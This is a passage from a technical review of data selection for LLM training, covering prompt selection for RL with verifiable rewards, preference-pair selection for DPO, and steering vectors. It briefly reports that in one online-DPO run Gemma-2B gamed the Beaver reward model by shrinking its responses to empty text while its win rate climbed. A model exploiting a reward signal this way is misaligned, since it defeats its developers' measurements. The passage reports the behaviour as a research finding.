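| Dynamic sampling | 56.5%, 30 h | 67.0%, 77 h | 66.2%, 4.9 h | 68.5%, 6.9 h |
| GPS | 56.5%, 16 h | 67.4%, 49 h | 66.6%, 3.4 h | 68.6%, 5.0 h |

GPS matched the accuracy of dynamic sampling with 31% to 34% as many rollouts. It generates the same number of rollouts per step as random selection, and its own computation adds an overhead of less than 1% per step. Runs with GPS took longer than those with random prompts in three of the four settings because the policy wrote longer responses. GPS also works with a version of PPO that samples one response per prompt, so a developer has no group of responses whose variance they could measure.

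*Difficulty-Estimated Policy Optimization* (DEPO; Zhao, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler predictor, built from the older language model BERT. The predictor uses only the question's text. After training for 100 steps on the policy's results, it keeps prompts with predicted pass rates between 0.2 and 0.8. Generating rollouts took 103 seconds per step with DEPO, versus 192 with the full *DAPO* method. A 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 39.4% on five maths benchmarks with DEPO, 37.9% with GRPO and 39.8% with *DAPO*.

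Other methods get the estimate from the language model itself. UFO-RL estimates the model's uncertainty about a prompt from a single forward pass, and *Internalizing Curriculum Judgment* relies on the model's own judgement of which prompts are useful.

### Keeping an estimate for each prompt

GRESO, which Zheng, Zhou and colleagues introduced in *Act Only When It Pays* (2025), keeps reward statistics for each prompt and tends to skip prompts whose samples all received the same reward within each recent group. It has no statistics for prompts that the policy has never tried, and its existing statistics become outdated as the policy improves.

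Okonkwo and colleagues designed ARCUS to allow for this ageing. It records each prompt's estimated pass rate on an arcsine scale, ψ = arcsin √p, which matches the function that GRPO's normalised update increases. The scale runs from 0 for prompts the policy never solves to about 1.57 for prompts it always solves. On this scale, an estimate from n rollouts has a variance of about 1/(4n) whatever the pass rate, except near the two ends. ARCUS can therefore combine old and new evidence with a Kalman filter, which averages them after weighting each by its certainty.

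At the start of training, every prompt has an estimate of 0.785, equivalent to a pass rate of 0.5, with a wide margin of uncertainty. If two of a prompt's first eight rollouts are correct, its estimate falls to 0.58, equivalent to a pass rate of 0.30. If none are correct, it falls to 0.18, equivalent to a pass rate of 0.03. The estimate stays above zero because eight failures don't rule out an occasional success.

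Before each training step, ARCUS slightly raises its estimate of every prompt's pass rate and makes the estimate less certain, because the policy has probably improved since it last tried the prompt. Two other history-based methods without this correction drifted towards prompts with true pass rates of 0.75 to 0.8, because their old estimates made those prompts seem harder than they were.

ARCUS favours prompts that are close to a target pass rate and likely to produce a mixed group. The target starts at 0.5 and moves towards harder prompts as long as few groups are likely to be unanimous. With groups of eight, it settled near 0.29, where 94% of groups are still mixed. ARCUS also samples 25% more prompts than it needs so it can drop unanimous groups. In experiments with three models, it generated 48% to 57% fewer rollouts than dynamic sampling and scored 1.1 to 1.2 points higher. These experiments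 did not include GPS, which, unlike ARCUS, can distinguish between two prompts that the policy has never tried.

In ARCUS, uncertainty mainly widens the range of prompts worth considering. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient RLVR Training via Weighted Mutual Information Data Selection*, make it part of what they select for. Their method, InSight, keeps counts of successes and failures for each prompt, usually starting from one of each. If these counts add up to n and the estimated pass rate is p̄, one more rollout is expected to reduce the variance of the estimate by

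p̄(1 − p̄) / (n + 1)²

The numerator is the usual reward variance. The denominator makes a prompt less valuable as evidence about it accumulates.

| Past results | Estimated pass rate | n | Expected reduction in variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never sampled | 0.5 | 2 | 0.0278 |
| 8 right out of 16 | 0.5 | 18 | 0.00069 |
| 0 right out of 8 | 0.1 | 10 | 0.00074 |

By this formula, sampling the first prompt is 40 times more informative than sampling the second, though a method that looked only at p̄ would rate them equally. Even the prompt with eight failures scores slightly above the one with eight successes in 16 attempts. InSight itself uses an entropy-based measure of information that covers several rollouts, and multiplies it by a weight that depends on p̄.

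That weight matters because learning a prompt's pass rate is different from improving the policy. Sampling a prompt already known to have a pass rate of 0.5 provides little new information about that rate, but it still produces the most reward variance. Zhou and colleagues argue that better estimates lead to better choices later, and report average gains of 1.41 points on planning and maths benchmarks and up to 2.2 times faster training. InSight also discounts old evidence, but only when it selects the prompt again, so the estimate for a prompt it stops choosing can become outdated. ARCUS instead makes every estimate less certain at each step.

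### Sampling a few rollouts first

Testing prompts briefly with the current policy avoids relying on outdated records. In *Spend Your Rollouts Where It Counts*, Kim, Yang and colleagues (2026) propose Pilot-Commit, which samples a few pilot rollouts for many prompts and generates the rest only for the prompts it keeps.

Suppose a developer wants to train on 128 prompts with 16 rollouts each. Pilot-Commit draws 384 prompts and samples eight pilot rollouts for each.

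| Right answers in the pilot | What happens to the prompt |
|---|---|
| 0 | It waits for a later pass through the data |
| 1 to 6 | It can receive eight more rollouts |
| 7 | It waits for a later pass through the data |
| 8 | The system removes it permanently |

The system takes 128 of the eligible prompts, samples eight more rollouts for each and trains on all 16. Any eligible prompts left over stay available for up to four steps. To save time, the system generates the pilot rollouts for the next step alongside the extra rollouts for the current one, so the pilots come from a slightly older policy. A step uses 4,096 rollouts, compared with 2,048 for GRPO and 6,144 for dynamic sampling from the same 384 prompts.

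The thresholds are asymmetric. A prompt with one right answer out of eight has the same estimated reward variance, 0.109, as a prompt with seven, but only the first goes on to the next stage. This is because pass rates usually rise during training, so a prompt with rare successes is probably moving towards a pass rate of 0.5, while one with rare failures has probably already passed it. In this example, a prompt with a true pass rate of 0.1 becomes eligible 57% of the time, compared with 19% for a prompt with a true pass rate of 0.9.

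There is some evidence that solved prompts stay solved. In a GRPO run, 81% of the prompts that the model solved every time in the second pass through the data were still fully solved in the third. Removing such prompts cut rollouts per step by 23% and left peak accuracy almost unchanged. The evidence for the upper threshold is weaker. In tests on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, moving or removing it made little difference to final accuracy. The lower threshold mattered slightly more, since removing it or raising it to 0.375 reduced accuracy a little.

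The next table shows how many rollouts each method needed to match GRPO's best average accuracy, with 16 rollouts per prompt. The last column shows how many times fewer rollouts Pilot-Commit needed than GRPO in separate runs with 64 or 128 rollouts per prompt.

| Model | Pilot-Commit (millions) | GRPO (millions) | Dynamic sampling (millions) | Saving over GRPO with larger groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
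| 1.5B | 1.93 | 1.97 | 4.49 | 1.5 times |
| 4B | 0.51 | 0.73 | 1.69 | 1.5 times |
| 8B | 0.47 | 0.63 | 1.26 | 1.5 times |
| 14B | 0.51 | 0.52 | Never reached it | 1.9 times |

With 16 rollouts per prompt, Pilot-Commit saved almost nothing over GRPO for the smallest and largest models. Each of its steps generates twice as many rollouts as a GRPO step, so it must reach the target in half as many steps to match GRPO's total. With larger groups, the pilot is a quarter of each prompt's rollouts, and each step generates 1.5 times as many as a GRPO step.

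*Learning as Reasoning Unfolds* (Jiang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman, 2026) avoids this extra computation with VIGOR, a method that divides GRPO's usual number of rollouts unevenly among the prompts. VIGOR first samples two rollouts for every prompt, then four more for the half with the highest reward variance, eight more for the top half of those, and 16 more for the top half of the remainder. In a batch of 64 prompts, 32 end up with two rollouts, 16 with six, eight with 14 and eight with 30. The total is 512, the same as sampling eight for every prompt.

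Two rollouts are a crude test because they give the same result half the time even at a pass rate of 0.5. But on average they differ for at most half of the prompts, so the first cut can usually keep every prompt whose rollouts differ and still have room for others.

Across four models, VIGOR's average accuracy on maths benchmarks was 0.5 to 1.3 points higher than GRPO's with the same number of rollouts. In the most favourable case, a 3-billion-parameter model reached a target accuracy with 2.3 times fewer rollouts. Because VIGOR needs no history, it can select prompts during the first pass through the data. Jiang and colleagues found that this pass alone could produce about 80% of the total improvement in their smaller models.

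### Choosing among rollouts already made

Xu, Savani and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Rollouts are Useful*, try to reduce the resources needed for policy updates rather than for sampling. Processors can generate many rollouts in parallel with relatively little memory, but updating the policy takes much more memory and communication. Their method, Policy Optimization with Down-Sampling (PODS), generates a large group of rollouts for each prompt and trains only on the subset whose rewards have the highest variance.

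Suppose a verifier gives eight rollouts scores of 10, 60, 65, 70, 75, 80, 85 and 90, and the developer wants to keep the four whose scores vary most. There are 70 possible subsets, but Xu and colleagues prove that the one with the highest variance always consists of some of the highest scores and some of the lowest. If a subset includes a score from the middle, swapping it for an unused score farther from the subset's mean never lowers the variance. The developer therefore has only five subsets to compare.

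| Scores kept | Variance |
|---|---|
| 10, 60, 65, 70 | 580 |
| 10, 60, 65, 90 | 842 |
| 10, 60, 85, 90 | 1,005 |
| 10, 80, 85, 90 | 1,067 |
| 75, 80, 85, 90 | 31 |

PODS keeps the rollouts that scored 10, 80, 85 and 90, then computes their advantages from the mean and standard deviation of those four scores. When rewards are 0 or 1, PODS keeps equal numbers of right and wrong rollouts if there are enough of each. From the eight answers to the question about 360, it would keep two of the three right ones and two of the five wrong ones. The right answers would have an advantage of +1 and the wrong ones −1, instead of +1.29 and −0.77 in the full group.

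This selection changes the mix of responses the policy trains on. If six of 64 rollouts are right and PODS keeps 16, the subset contains all six right ones and ten wrong ones. Right rollouts make up 38% of the training data, compared with 9% of the original 64. A random subset would preserve the original share on average. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that PODS does not train on a representative sample of the policy's responses, which may make it unsuitable for algorithms that require one.

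PODS reached higher accuracy than GRPO in less time in all three experiments with a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. Two experiments used one GPU, with GSM8K as the training data in one and MATH in the other, and the third used eight faster GPUs and GSM8K. In the single-GPU runs, PODS generated four times as many rollouts per prompt as GRPO and trained on the same number. The eight-GPU run is a more direct test of selection, because both methods generated the same total number of rollouts and PODS trained on a quarter of them.

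On GSM8K, keeping the highest-variance subset of rollouts also worked better than keeping a random subset or the highest-scoring rollouts. With 16 rollouts kept, performance peaked at a group size of 64 and fell with larger groups, which took longer to generate. Keeping only two or four of the 64 rollouts also reduced performance.

PODS is much less attractive if generating rollouts takes most of the training time. With groups of 32, Jiang and colleagues found that it needed 5.34 times as many rollouts as VIGOR, and 3.97 times as much time, to reach the same accuracy. The time rollouts take relative to policy updates varies between systems. In the GPS experiments, updating the policy took between 1.3 and 3 times as long as generating an ordinary batch. In a 14-billion-parameter GRPO run from the Pilot-Commit experiments, the two steps took almost the same time.

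### More prompts or more samples per prompt?

Pilot-Commit and VIGOR concentrate rollouts on fewer prompts. Choi, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic*, present an argument for spreading them out. If a batch contains B rollouts, with m for each prompt, the variance of the gradient estimate is

(Σ_w + m · Σ_b) / B

Here Σ_w measures how much the gradient varies between rollouts for the same prompt, and Σ_b measures how much the average gradient varies between prompts. The formula assumes that the developer draws prompts at random and already has a fixed baseline for each. Sampling the same prompt again adds information about that prompt only, so for a fixed number of rollouts, the estimate is least noisy with one rollout per prompt. If Σ_b were a tenth of Σ_w, using eight rollouts per prompt instead of one would increase the variance by 64%.

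Choi and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model to compare one rollout from each of B prompts with eight rollouts from each of B/8 prompts. The gradient was consistently noisier with eight rollouts per prompt, and the difference was larger when the prompts came from several domains rather than only from maths.

The comparison doesn't count the rollouts used to compute the baselines, which were generated separately in advance, eight per prompt. For a batch of 1,024 rollouts, the version with one rollout per prompt would need another 8,192 for its baselines, while the version with eight per prompt would need only 1,024. Plain GRPO can't use one rollout per prompt, because the group mean would equal the rollout's own reward and the advantage would always be zero.

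To get around this, Choi and colleagues predict the baseline with a linear model trained on the policy's internal activations and its uncertainty about the tokens it generates. Their method, POISE, samples two rollouts per prompt and computes the baseline for each from the other's activations, since using a rollout's own activations would bias the gradient. In experiments covering six domains, POISE outperformed *DAPO* with the same amount of compute, where *DAPO* used eight rollouts per prompt.

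The formula describes noise when every prompt gets the same number of rollouts, while Pilot-Commit and VIGOR are designed to find prompts with a stronger signal. A batch of many different prompts may have little noise but also little signal if the policy nearly always fails most of them. This result therefore doesn't show that concentrating rollouts is a mistake.

The exact division of rollouts may also affect final accuracy less than it affects noise. In one Pilot-Commit experiment, the researchers generated 12,288 rollouts per step and varied how many went to the pilot. Final accuracy was similar across these settings, even though the number of rollouts per prompt used in each update ranged from about 40 to 80. Khatri and colleagues' results on group size are consistent with this.

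## Does a wide spread of responses make better preference data?

When no program can check an answer, developers often use preference tuning, which trains the policy to favour the better of two responses. A spread in quality matters here too, because two equally good responses give the policy no difference in quality to learn from. But the developer has to choose which prompts to use and which two responses to take from each, and a wide spread may help with one choice more than the other.

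### How DPO learns from a pair

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced the most widely used method in *Direct Preference Optimization* (DPO). Earlier methods used reinforcement learning to maximise a reward model's scores, with a penalty for moving away from the reference model. The best policy under that objective has a known formula. Rearranging it gives the reward of a response y in terms of the policy π and the reference model π_ref:

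r̂(y) = β · log(π(y) / π_ref(y))

plus a term that is the same for every response to the prompt. This r̂ is the implicit reward, and β sets the strength of the penalty. DPO also assumes the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that a person prefers one response to another is σ(difference in reward), where σ is the logistic function. The shared term cancels in the difference, which leaves a loss that needs no separate reward model:

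loss = −log σ(r̂(chosen) − r̂(rejected))

Each update raises the probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one, with a weight of σ(r̂(rejected) − r̂(chosen)). At the start of training, the policy is identical to the reference model, so every implicit reward is 0 and every pair has a weight of 0.5. If training then makes the chosen response ten times as likely and the rejected one a tenth as likely, the implicit rewards differ by 0.46 at β = 0.1, and the weight falls to 0.39. If the probabilities move the other way, the weight rises to 0.61.

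DPO's loss uses only the order of the two responses, not the scores that a judge or reward model gave them, so a pair with scores of 9 and 8.9 starts with the same weight as a pair with scores of 9 and 2. *Reward-Weighted Preference Optimization for Selective Combinatorial Optimization Problems* (2026) gives an example of the problem this can cause. In one pair, the reward gap (the difference between the two scores) is large, and the model gives the correct preference a probability of about 50%. In another, the gap is negligible, and the model gives the correct preference a probability of only 8%. The weights are 0.5 and 0.92, so the pair with the negligible gap has more influence on training. The paper corrects this by weighting each pair by its reward gap. A developer can also take the gap into account when choosing pairs, before training starts.

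### Choosing prompts by preference variance

In *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2025) propose a measure for choosing prompts. Preference variance, or PVar, is the variance of the preference probability across pairs of responses to one prompt:

PVar = Var[σ(r(y_i) − r(y_j))]

Every pair counts in both orders, so the average probability is always 0.5, and PVar can't exceed 0.25. Guo and colleagues estimate PVar by sampling five responses and scoring them with a fixed reward model. The table shows the calculation for three invented prompts.

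| Scores of five responses | Average score | Best minus worst | Reward variance | PVar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8.0, 8.1, 8.2, 8.3, 8.4 | 8.2 | 0.4 | 0.02 | 0.003 |
| 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 0.129 |
| 0, 0, 0, 0, 10 | 2 | 10 | 16 | 0.100 |

The responses to the first prompt are all good, but they carry little preference signal because even the best would beat the worst only 60% of the time. Responses to the second prompt score much lower on average, and that prompt has about 40 times the PVar.

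PVar is closely related to reward variance. When scores are close together, PVar is roughly an eighth of the reward variance. When every score is 0 or 1, PVar is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the pass rate, so the two measures rank prompts identically. They differ when a few scores are extreme. The third prompt has eight times the reward variance of the second but a lower PVar, because the logistic function flattens out, so a gap of 10 makes a preference only slightly more certain than a gap of 4.

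Guo and colleagues adapted the vanishing-gradient theorem of Razin and colleagues to DPO. For one prompt,

‖∇L‖ ≤ 8 · β · L_max · γ · PVar^(1/3)

where L_max is the maximum response length and γ again measures how strongly the network's raw scores respond to its parameters. If PVar falls by a factor of 1,000, the limit falls by a factor of 10.

This theorem supports the method less than it appears to. Its PVar is computed from the policy's own implicit rewards, which are all 0 when training starts. The limit on the gradient would then also be 0, yet DPO gives every pair a weight of 0.5 and does learn. The mismatch arises because the proof treats the chosen and rejected responses as two independent draws from the policy, which ignores the preference label.

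With the label included, if people prefer the first of two responses with Bradley–Terry probability p, the average initial gradient from that pair is proportional to p − 0.5. Prompts with low PVar under people's true rewards therefore give a small gradient on average. But a developer usually collects only one label per pair, and the gradients would cancel only over many labels. That single label has a weight of 0.5 however close the responses are, so a close pair may produce a full-sized update in an unreliable direction, which is a different problem from a vanishing gradient.

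A second theorem adds error terms to cover PVar calculated with an external reward model. One is twice the largest disagreement between the policy's implicit rewards and the reward model's scores. For the second prompt in the table, this term would be at least 8 at the start of training, while the maximum PVar is 0.25, so a developer can't use the theorem to pick prompts.

The experiments by Guo and colleagues are better evidence. They trained three versions of each of two models, using the half of the prompts with the highest PVar, a random half, or the half with the lowest. The table shows win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, where a GPT-4 model compares responses to 805 prompts with reference responses. The rates are corrected for the judge's preference for long answers.

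| Model and source of prompts | Highest PVar (%) | Random (%) | Lowest PVar (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, UltraFeedback | 36.2 | 34.9 | 34.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Chatbot Arena | 36.2 | 33.6 | 32.9 |
| Mistral-7B, UltraFeedback | 31.2 | 31.0 | 30.1 |
| Mistral-7B, Chatbot Arena | 32.5 | 29.1 | 28.2 |

The high-PVar half never did worse than the random half in the table, on the uncorrected win rate, or on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult prompts. But the gains are small. Those in the table range from 0.2 to 3.4 points, and each score typically has a standard error of 1 to 2 points.

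In these runs, each pair used the highest-scoring response as the chosen one and the lowest-scoring response as the rejected one, so prompts with high PVar also tended to have wide reward gaps. To separate the two effects, the researchers compared selecting prompts by PVar with selecting the half of the prompts with the largest reward gaps. PVar did better in all six comparisons, by 0.4 to 2.1 points on the corrected win rate.

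Guo and colleagues also trained Llama-3.1-8B on existing UltraFeedback pairs. Training on the tenth of the prompts with the highest PVar gave a corrected win rate of 34.3%, compared with 32.5% for the full dataset. UltraFeedback's preferences come from automated scoring, as Qi, Xu and Jin (2025) explain in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, although Guo and colleagues describe the labels as human. More importantly, the experiment has no random tenth for comparison, so it shows that a tenth of the data can be enough, but not that PVar is the reason.

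A wide spread can also be a sign of a poor prompt. In *R.I.P.*, Yu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) assume that poor prompts produce responses that are low in quality and high in variance. They therefore filter out prompts with low-quality rejected responses and wide reward gaps. They report gains over unfiltered data of 9.4% on AlpacaEval 2's corrected win rate and 8.7% on Arena-Hard with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which Guo and colleagues also used.

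These results are hard to reconcile with PVar if only the spread of scores matters. They make more sense if the level of the scores, which PVar ignores, matters too. *On the Role of Difficult Prompts in Self-Play Preference Optimization* (2025) ranked prompts by the average reward of their sampled responses. Training on the quarter with the lowest averages produced a worse model than training on an equal number of easier prompts, and adding that quarter to the rest didn't improve the model. A vague prompt and a demanding one can both have widely spread scores, but only the demanding one is likely to be useful for training.

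### Which two responses?

After choosing a prompt, developers commonly pair its best response with its worst. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026), for example, describes sampling four responses per prompt and scoring them with a judge model. The developers made the highest-scoring response the chosen one and the lowest-scoring the rejected one. For helpfulness data, they kept a pair only if the best response scored above 6 and beat the worst by at least 2 points. They also dropped pairs in which one response was more than 1.5 times as long as the other, so that the model wouldn't learn to prefer a certain length.

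Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) tested the alternatives systematically in *Finding the Sweet Spot*. They sampled many responses to each prompt and treated the scores as a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation SD. They marked seven points on this curve: the minimum, μ − 2 SD, μ − SD, μ, μ + SD, μ + 2 SD and the maximum. Taking two points at a time gives 21 kinds of pair, and in each pair the higher-scoring response is the chosen one. They trained four models on each kind separately, 84 in total.

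Preference pairs usually worked best when the chosen response's reward was two standard deviations above the mean and the rejected response's reward was two below. Pairs with small reward gaps did badly. Pairing the highest-reward response with the lowest gives the widest gap, but this wasn't the best choice either, and its results got worse as the number of samples grew.

The more responses a developer samples, the further apart the best and worst scores tend to be. If scores follow a bell curve, the average gap is 2.1 SD for four responses, 3.9 SD for 25 (about the same as between the two winning points), and 5.0 SD for 100. A developer who samples four responses, the number used for LLM-jp-4, is unlikely to end up with a pair that is too far apart. With 100, the lowest-scoring response may be garbled text that the policy would almost never write again, and the highest-scoring may be one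 that the reward model scores too highly.

Some of the benefit attributed to a wide reward gap may come from the quality of the chosen response. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) varied the quality of one response while holding the other fixed. Improving the chosen response raised results on every benchmark when the rejected response was fixed at the lowest quality. Making the rejected response worse had no consistent effect when the chosen response was fixed at the highest quality, although it widened the gap just as much. These results fit the finding that the rejected response shouldn't be as bad as possible, and they mean that a pair with scores of 9 and 6 could well be more useful than one with scores of 5 and 1.

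### Close pairs or clear pairs?

Several other studies favour wide gaps. Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue for them in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, and report that the conclusion also holds for DPO. *Less is More* (2025) recommends choosing pairs with wide margins to protect against noisy data.

*Are Easier or Harder Examples Better?* (Wibisono, Ismail and colleagues, ICLR 2026) tries to settle the question by removing errors in the reward scores. The researchers assume access to an oracle reward model, which gives the true score of every response, and call a pair easier if its reward gap is larger. Easier pairs consistently gave better results in reward-model training, DPO and GRPO, particularly with smaller base models. Training on the easiest 20% of the data often matched or beat training on the full set. The advantage persisted when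 the researchers added noise to the reward estimates.

Qi and colleagues seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They select the pairs with the smallest implicit reward gaps, calculated with a preference-trained model and the version of it from before that training, and use them to train a different model. Their argument is based on the weight DPO gives each pair. The weight is 0.5 when the implicit gap is 0, and close to 0 when the gap is large and positive, meaning the model already separates the two responses.

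The table shows corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0 for an 8-billion-parameter Tulu 3 model trained with DPO.

| Dataset | Smallest implicit gaps, 10% of pairs (%) | Random 10% (%) | All pairs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHP | 17.9 | 16.6 | 17.8 |
| Skywork | 20.6 | 19.6 | 18.1 |
| UltraFeedback | 18.4 | 17.5 | 18.4 |
| RLHFlow | 19.9 | 18.6 | 18.7 |

Selection beat a random tenth by about one point on each dataset. On Skywork, even the random tenth beat the full dataset by 1.5 points, which is why it matters that the PVar experiment did not include a random tenth. When Qi and colleagues trained reward models instead, their selection again beat a random tenth on all four datasets, but it did worse than the full data on three.

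Their gradient argument has two problems. It applies to the model in training, which gives every pair a weight of 0.5 at the start, but the implicit gaps come from another model. It also assumes that no gap is negative. The method ranks pairs by the signed gap, so it first takes any pairs where the selecting model prefers the rejected response. Some of these will be pairs that the model gets wrong and could learn from, and others will be mislabeled.

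Much of the disagreement disappears when we distinguish the two kinds of gap. The reward gap measures how much better the chosen response is than the rejected one, according to a reward model. The implicit gap measures how far a policy already separates the two responses. *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) combines them into a score called alignment potential, which is the size of the reward gap minus the size of the implicit gap. The first three pairs in the table are invented, and the last comes from a real dataset.

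| Pair | Reward gap | Implicit gap | Alignment potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear, and already learned | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Clear, but not yet learned | 6 | 1 | 5 |
| Close | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Clear, but with the wrong label | 6.2 | −5.5 | 0.7 |

A rule that favours large reward gaps can't distinguish the first pair from the second, and a rule that favours small implicit gaps ranks the third above both. Alignment potential selects the second pair, which has a real difference that the model hasn't learned yet.

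In the last pair, the reward model gave the higher score to a wrong answer, while the language model preferred the right one. Subtracting the signed implicit gap would give 11.7, nearly seven times the dataset's average for that measure, and the pair would be among the first selected. Taking absolute values gives 0.7, below the average of about 1.3. The drawback is that a pair also gets a low score when the language model strongly prefers the wrong answer, even if the pair's label is correct.

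Huang and colleagues trained two models on the 40% of pairs that scored highest on each measure. Selecting pairs with large reward gaps or small implicit gaps worked better than selecting a random 40%. Alignment potential, which combines the two gaps, did best, beating random selection by 2.5 and 6.2 points on AlpacaEval 2's corrected win rate. Since DPO's implicit rewards are all 0 before training, they used a substitute based on the average log-probability per token. Alignment potential also depends on β, which has to be tuned to put the two gaps on a comparable scale.

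Label noise explains another part of the disagreement. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a labeller picks the worse response 45% of the time when the true rewards differ by 0.2, 27% of the time when they differ by 1, and 2% of the time when they differ by 4. Close pairs therefore contain most of the wrong labels, and DPO initially weights them as heavily as any other pair. *Principled Data Selection for Alignment* (2025) found that difficult pairs, those with a high DPO loss on held-out data, reduced performance across four models and two datasets. The drop was larger on the dataset known to contain mislabelled pairs.

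If easier pairs also do better with an oracle, noise can't be the whole explanation. A model's capacity may matter too. *Principled Data Selection for Alignment* argues that capacity determines how difficult a pair can be before it does harm, which fits the finding by Wibisono and colleagues that smaller models benefit most from easy pairs.

DPO itself may be part of the problem. In *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) divided UltraFeedback into three groups by reward gap and trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model with DPO on 5,000 pairs from each. Performance fell steadily as the gaps narrowed. When two responses are nearly alike, DPO can lower the probability of both, an effect known as likelihood displacement.

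Close pairs became useful, however, when the researchers trained the model to imitate the chosen response. They used DPO on pairs whose scores differ by at least 0.5, then supervised fine-tuning on the other 7,387, and this improved on plain DPO on three benchmarks. The chosen response can still be good even when the two scores are too close for the pair to be useful in DPO. This matters because about half of the pairs in UltraFeedback have scores that differ by less than 1.0.

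*Principled Data Selection for Alignment* still conflicts with Qi and colleagues, because it favors pairs with a low DPO loss, which have large implicit gaps, and they favor pairs with small ones. Qi and colleagues also tested low-loss selection, and it never beat a random tenth of the data on the corrected win rate. Keeping only the easiest tenth is much harsher than removing the most difficult pairs, and may leave a model with little to learn. That could explain why low-loss selection did poorly, but not why the pairs with the smallest implicit gaps did well. The answer may depend on the model, as *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment* argues, calling for selection rules that adapt to each one.

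### Random selection as a rival

Most of these studies select from a fixed dataset. In online DPO, the current policy generates new responses throughout training, and a judge labels them. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested whether actively choosing the pairs is worth the effort in this setting.

The experiments used Gemma-2B, Qwen3-1.7B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-7B, trained on data for harmlessness, helpfulness and general instruction-following, though not every model was trained on every task. The judges were three reward models (DeBERTa, Skywork and Beaver) and three sizes of GPT-5. The active method first ranks prompts by the entropy of the policy's responses, estimated as the average negative log-probability of a sample of them. It then selects the pairs with the largest implicit reward gaps from the top-ranked prompts. The baseline picks pairs at random, with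 the same number of labels and training steps.

Active selection did not consistently improve on random selection. Random selection had the higher average win rate in 17 of the 27 combinations of task, judge and model, and active selection in the other 10. With GPT-5 models as judges, Qwen2.5-7B won 53% to 58% of comparisons with its starting model after training on randomly selected data, and 49% to 52% after training on actively selected data. Oh and colleagues suggest that responses from the current policy are already so informative that a random sample of them is enough.

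Win rates could also be misleading. In one run, Gemma-2B learned to score well on the Beaver reward model by writing shorter and shorter responses. They averaged 206 characters at the start, and by step 500 all 16 sampled responses were empty, while the win rate rose above 70%. The researchers therefore also measured accuracy on seven standard benchmarks.

On this measure, active selection sometimes helped, most clearly for Gemma-2B on the harmlessness task. With random selection, the model's benchmark accuracy fell by an average of 9.6 points under Beaver and 12.4 under DeBERTa. With active selection, it changed by less than half a point in both cases. These average drops each come from three runs and have standard deviations of 14 to 16 points, as would be expected if one of the three runs had collapsed.

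Active selection didn't reliably prevent collapses. It also avoided a collapse for Llama-3.2-3B on the harmlessness task when DeBERTa was the judge, but on UltraFeedback with the same judge, that model lost 9.4 points with active selection and gained 1.1 with random selection. When Skywork was the judge, Gemma-2B lost more than 9 points on UltraFeedback under either method.

These results count against one active method, but they don't test selection by reward variance or PVar. Entropy measures how varied the responses are, regardless of quality. A request for a short poem might produce eight very different poems of equal merit, so it would have high entropy and almost no PVar. Taking the pairs with the largest implicit gaps is also the opposite of what Qi and colleagues recommend. If the judge agrees with the policy's ranking, DPO gives such pairs a low weight. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026)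 provides a framework for comparing several active methods on the same data, including two designed to find pairs with a large difference in quality.

Speed is another argument for random selection. One cycle of choosing pairs, labelling them and updating the policy took 9 seconds without active selection and 181 seconds with it, about 20 times as long. When a model supplies the labels, the developer could use that time to label more random pairs. The extra computing time would matter less if people had to make each comparison.

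## How is disagreement among samples used in steering?

Preference tuning uses a better and a worse response to change a model's weights, while steering uses a similar contrast to change the model's behaviour without changing its weights. A developer can steer a model by adding a vector to its activations as it generates text, or by looking for a better system prompt (the standing instructions that the model reads before the user's message).

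### Subtracting one average from another

To build a steering vector, a developer collects two sets of responses, one that shows the desired behaviour and one that doesn't. The developer runs the model on both sets, records its activations at a chosen layer, and subtracts one average from the other:

s = (mean activation with the behaviour) − (mean activation without it)

As the model generates text, the software adds the steering vector s, multiplied by a strength λ, to the model's activations at that layer. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) describes two common ways to compute s. Activation addition takes the difference in activations between one pair of prompts, while contrastive activation addition (CAA) averages the differences over many pairs. Averaging cancels much of the random variation and keeps whatever differs consistently between the two sets of prompts.

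In CAA, the developer usually supplies both responses. For honesty, the developer might follow the question "Is the sky often blue?" with "Yes" in one copy and "No" in the other. This gives a pair for every question, whatever the model would have answered. A method that uses the model's own rollouts gets a pair for a question only when the rollouts for that question receive different scores.

### Keeping the question fixed

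The subtraction also keeps consistent differences that the developer doesn't want. Suppose a model solves a geometry question 90% of the time and an algebra question 10% of the time, and the developer samples ten rollouts for each. If the developer pools the results, the right answers are nine about geometry and one about algebra, and the wrong answers are the reverse. Let g and a be the average activations that the two topics produce, and c the change that comes with being right. The pooled difference is

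c + 0.8(g − a)

so steering along it would partly push the model towards geometry. Subtracting within each question gives c both times, because the topic cancels.

In *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026), the steering score of a method based on averages fell from 0.565 to 0.306 when about 90% of the examples came from one group of topics. Removing the topic direction from the vector raised the score to 0.583.

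Comparing different questions can still make sense when the steering vector is meant to reflect the question. *Hallucination reduction with CASAL* (2025), for example, contrasts questions that a model can answer with questions that it can't, so that the model learns when to abstain. The same approach is riskier in *COMPASS* (2026), which builds a "correctness direction" from problems the model solved and problems it failed, because the two sets may also differ in subject and difficulty.

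A question that the model always answers correctly supplies no contrast, and one that it nearly always answers correctly supplies a noisy one. If activations vary between rollouts with variance v, the difference between the right and wrong averages has variance

v / (n · p̂(1 − p̂))

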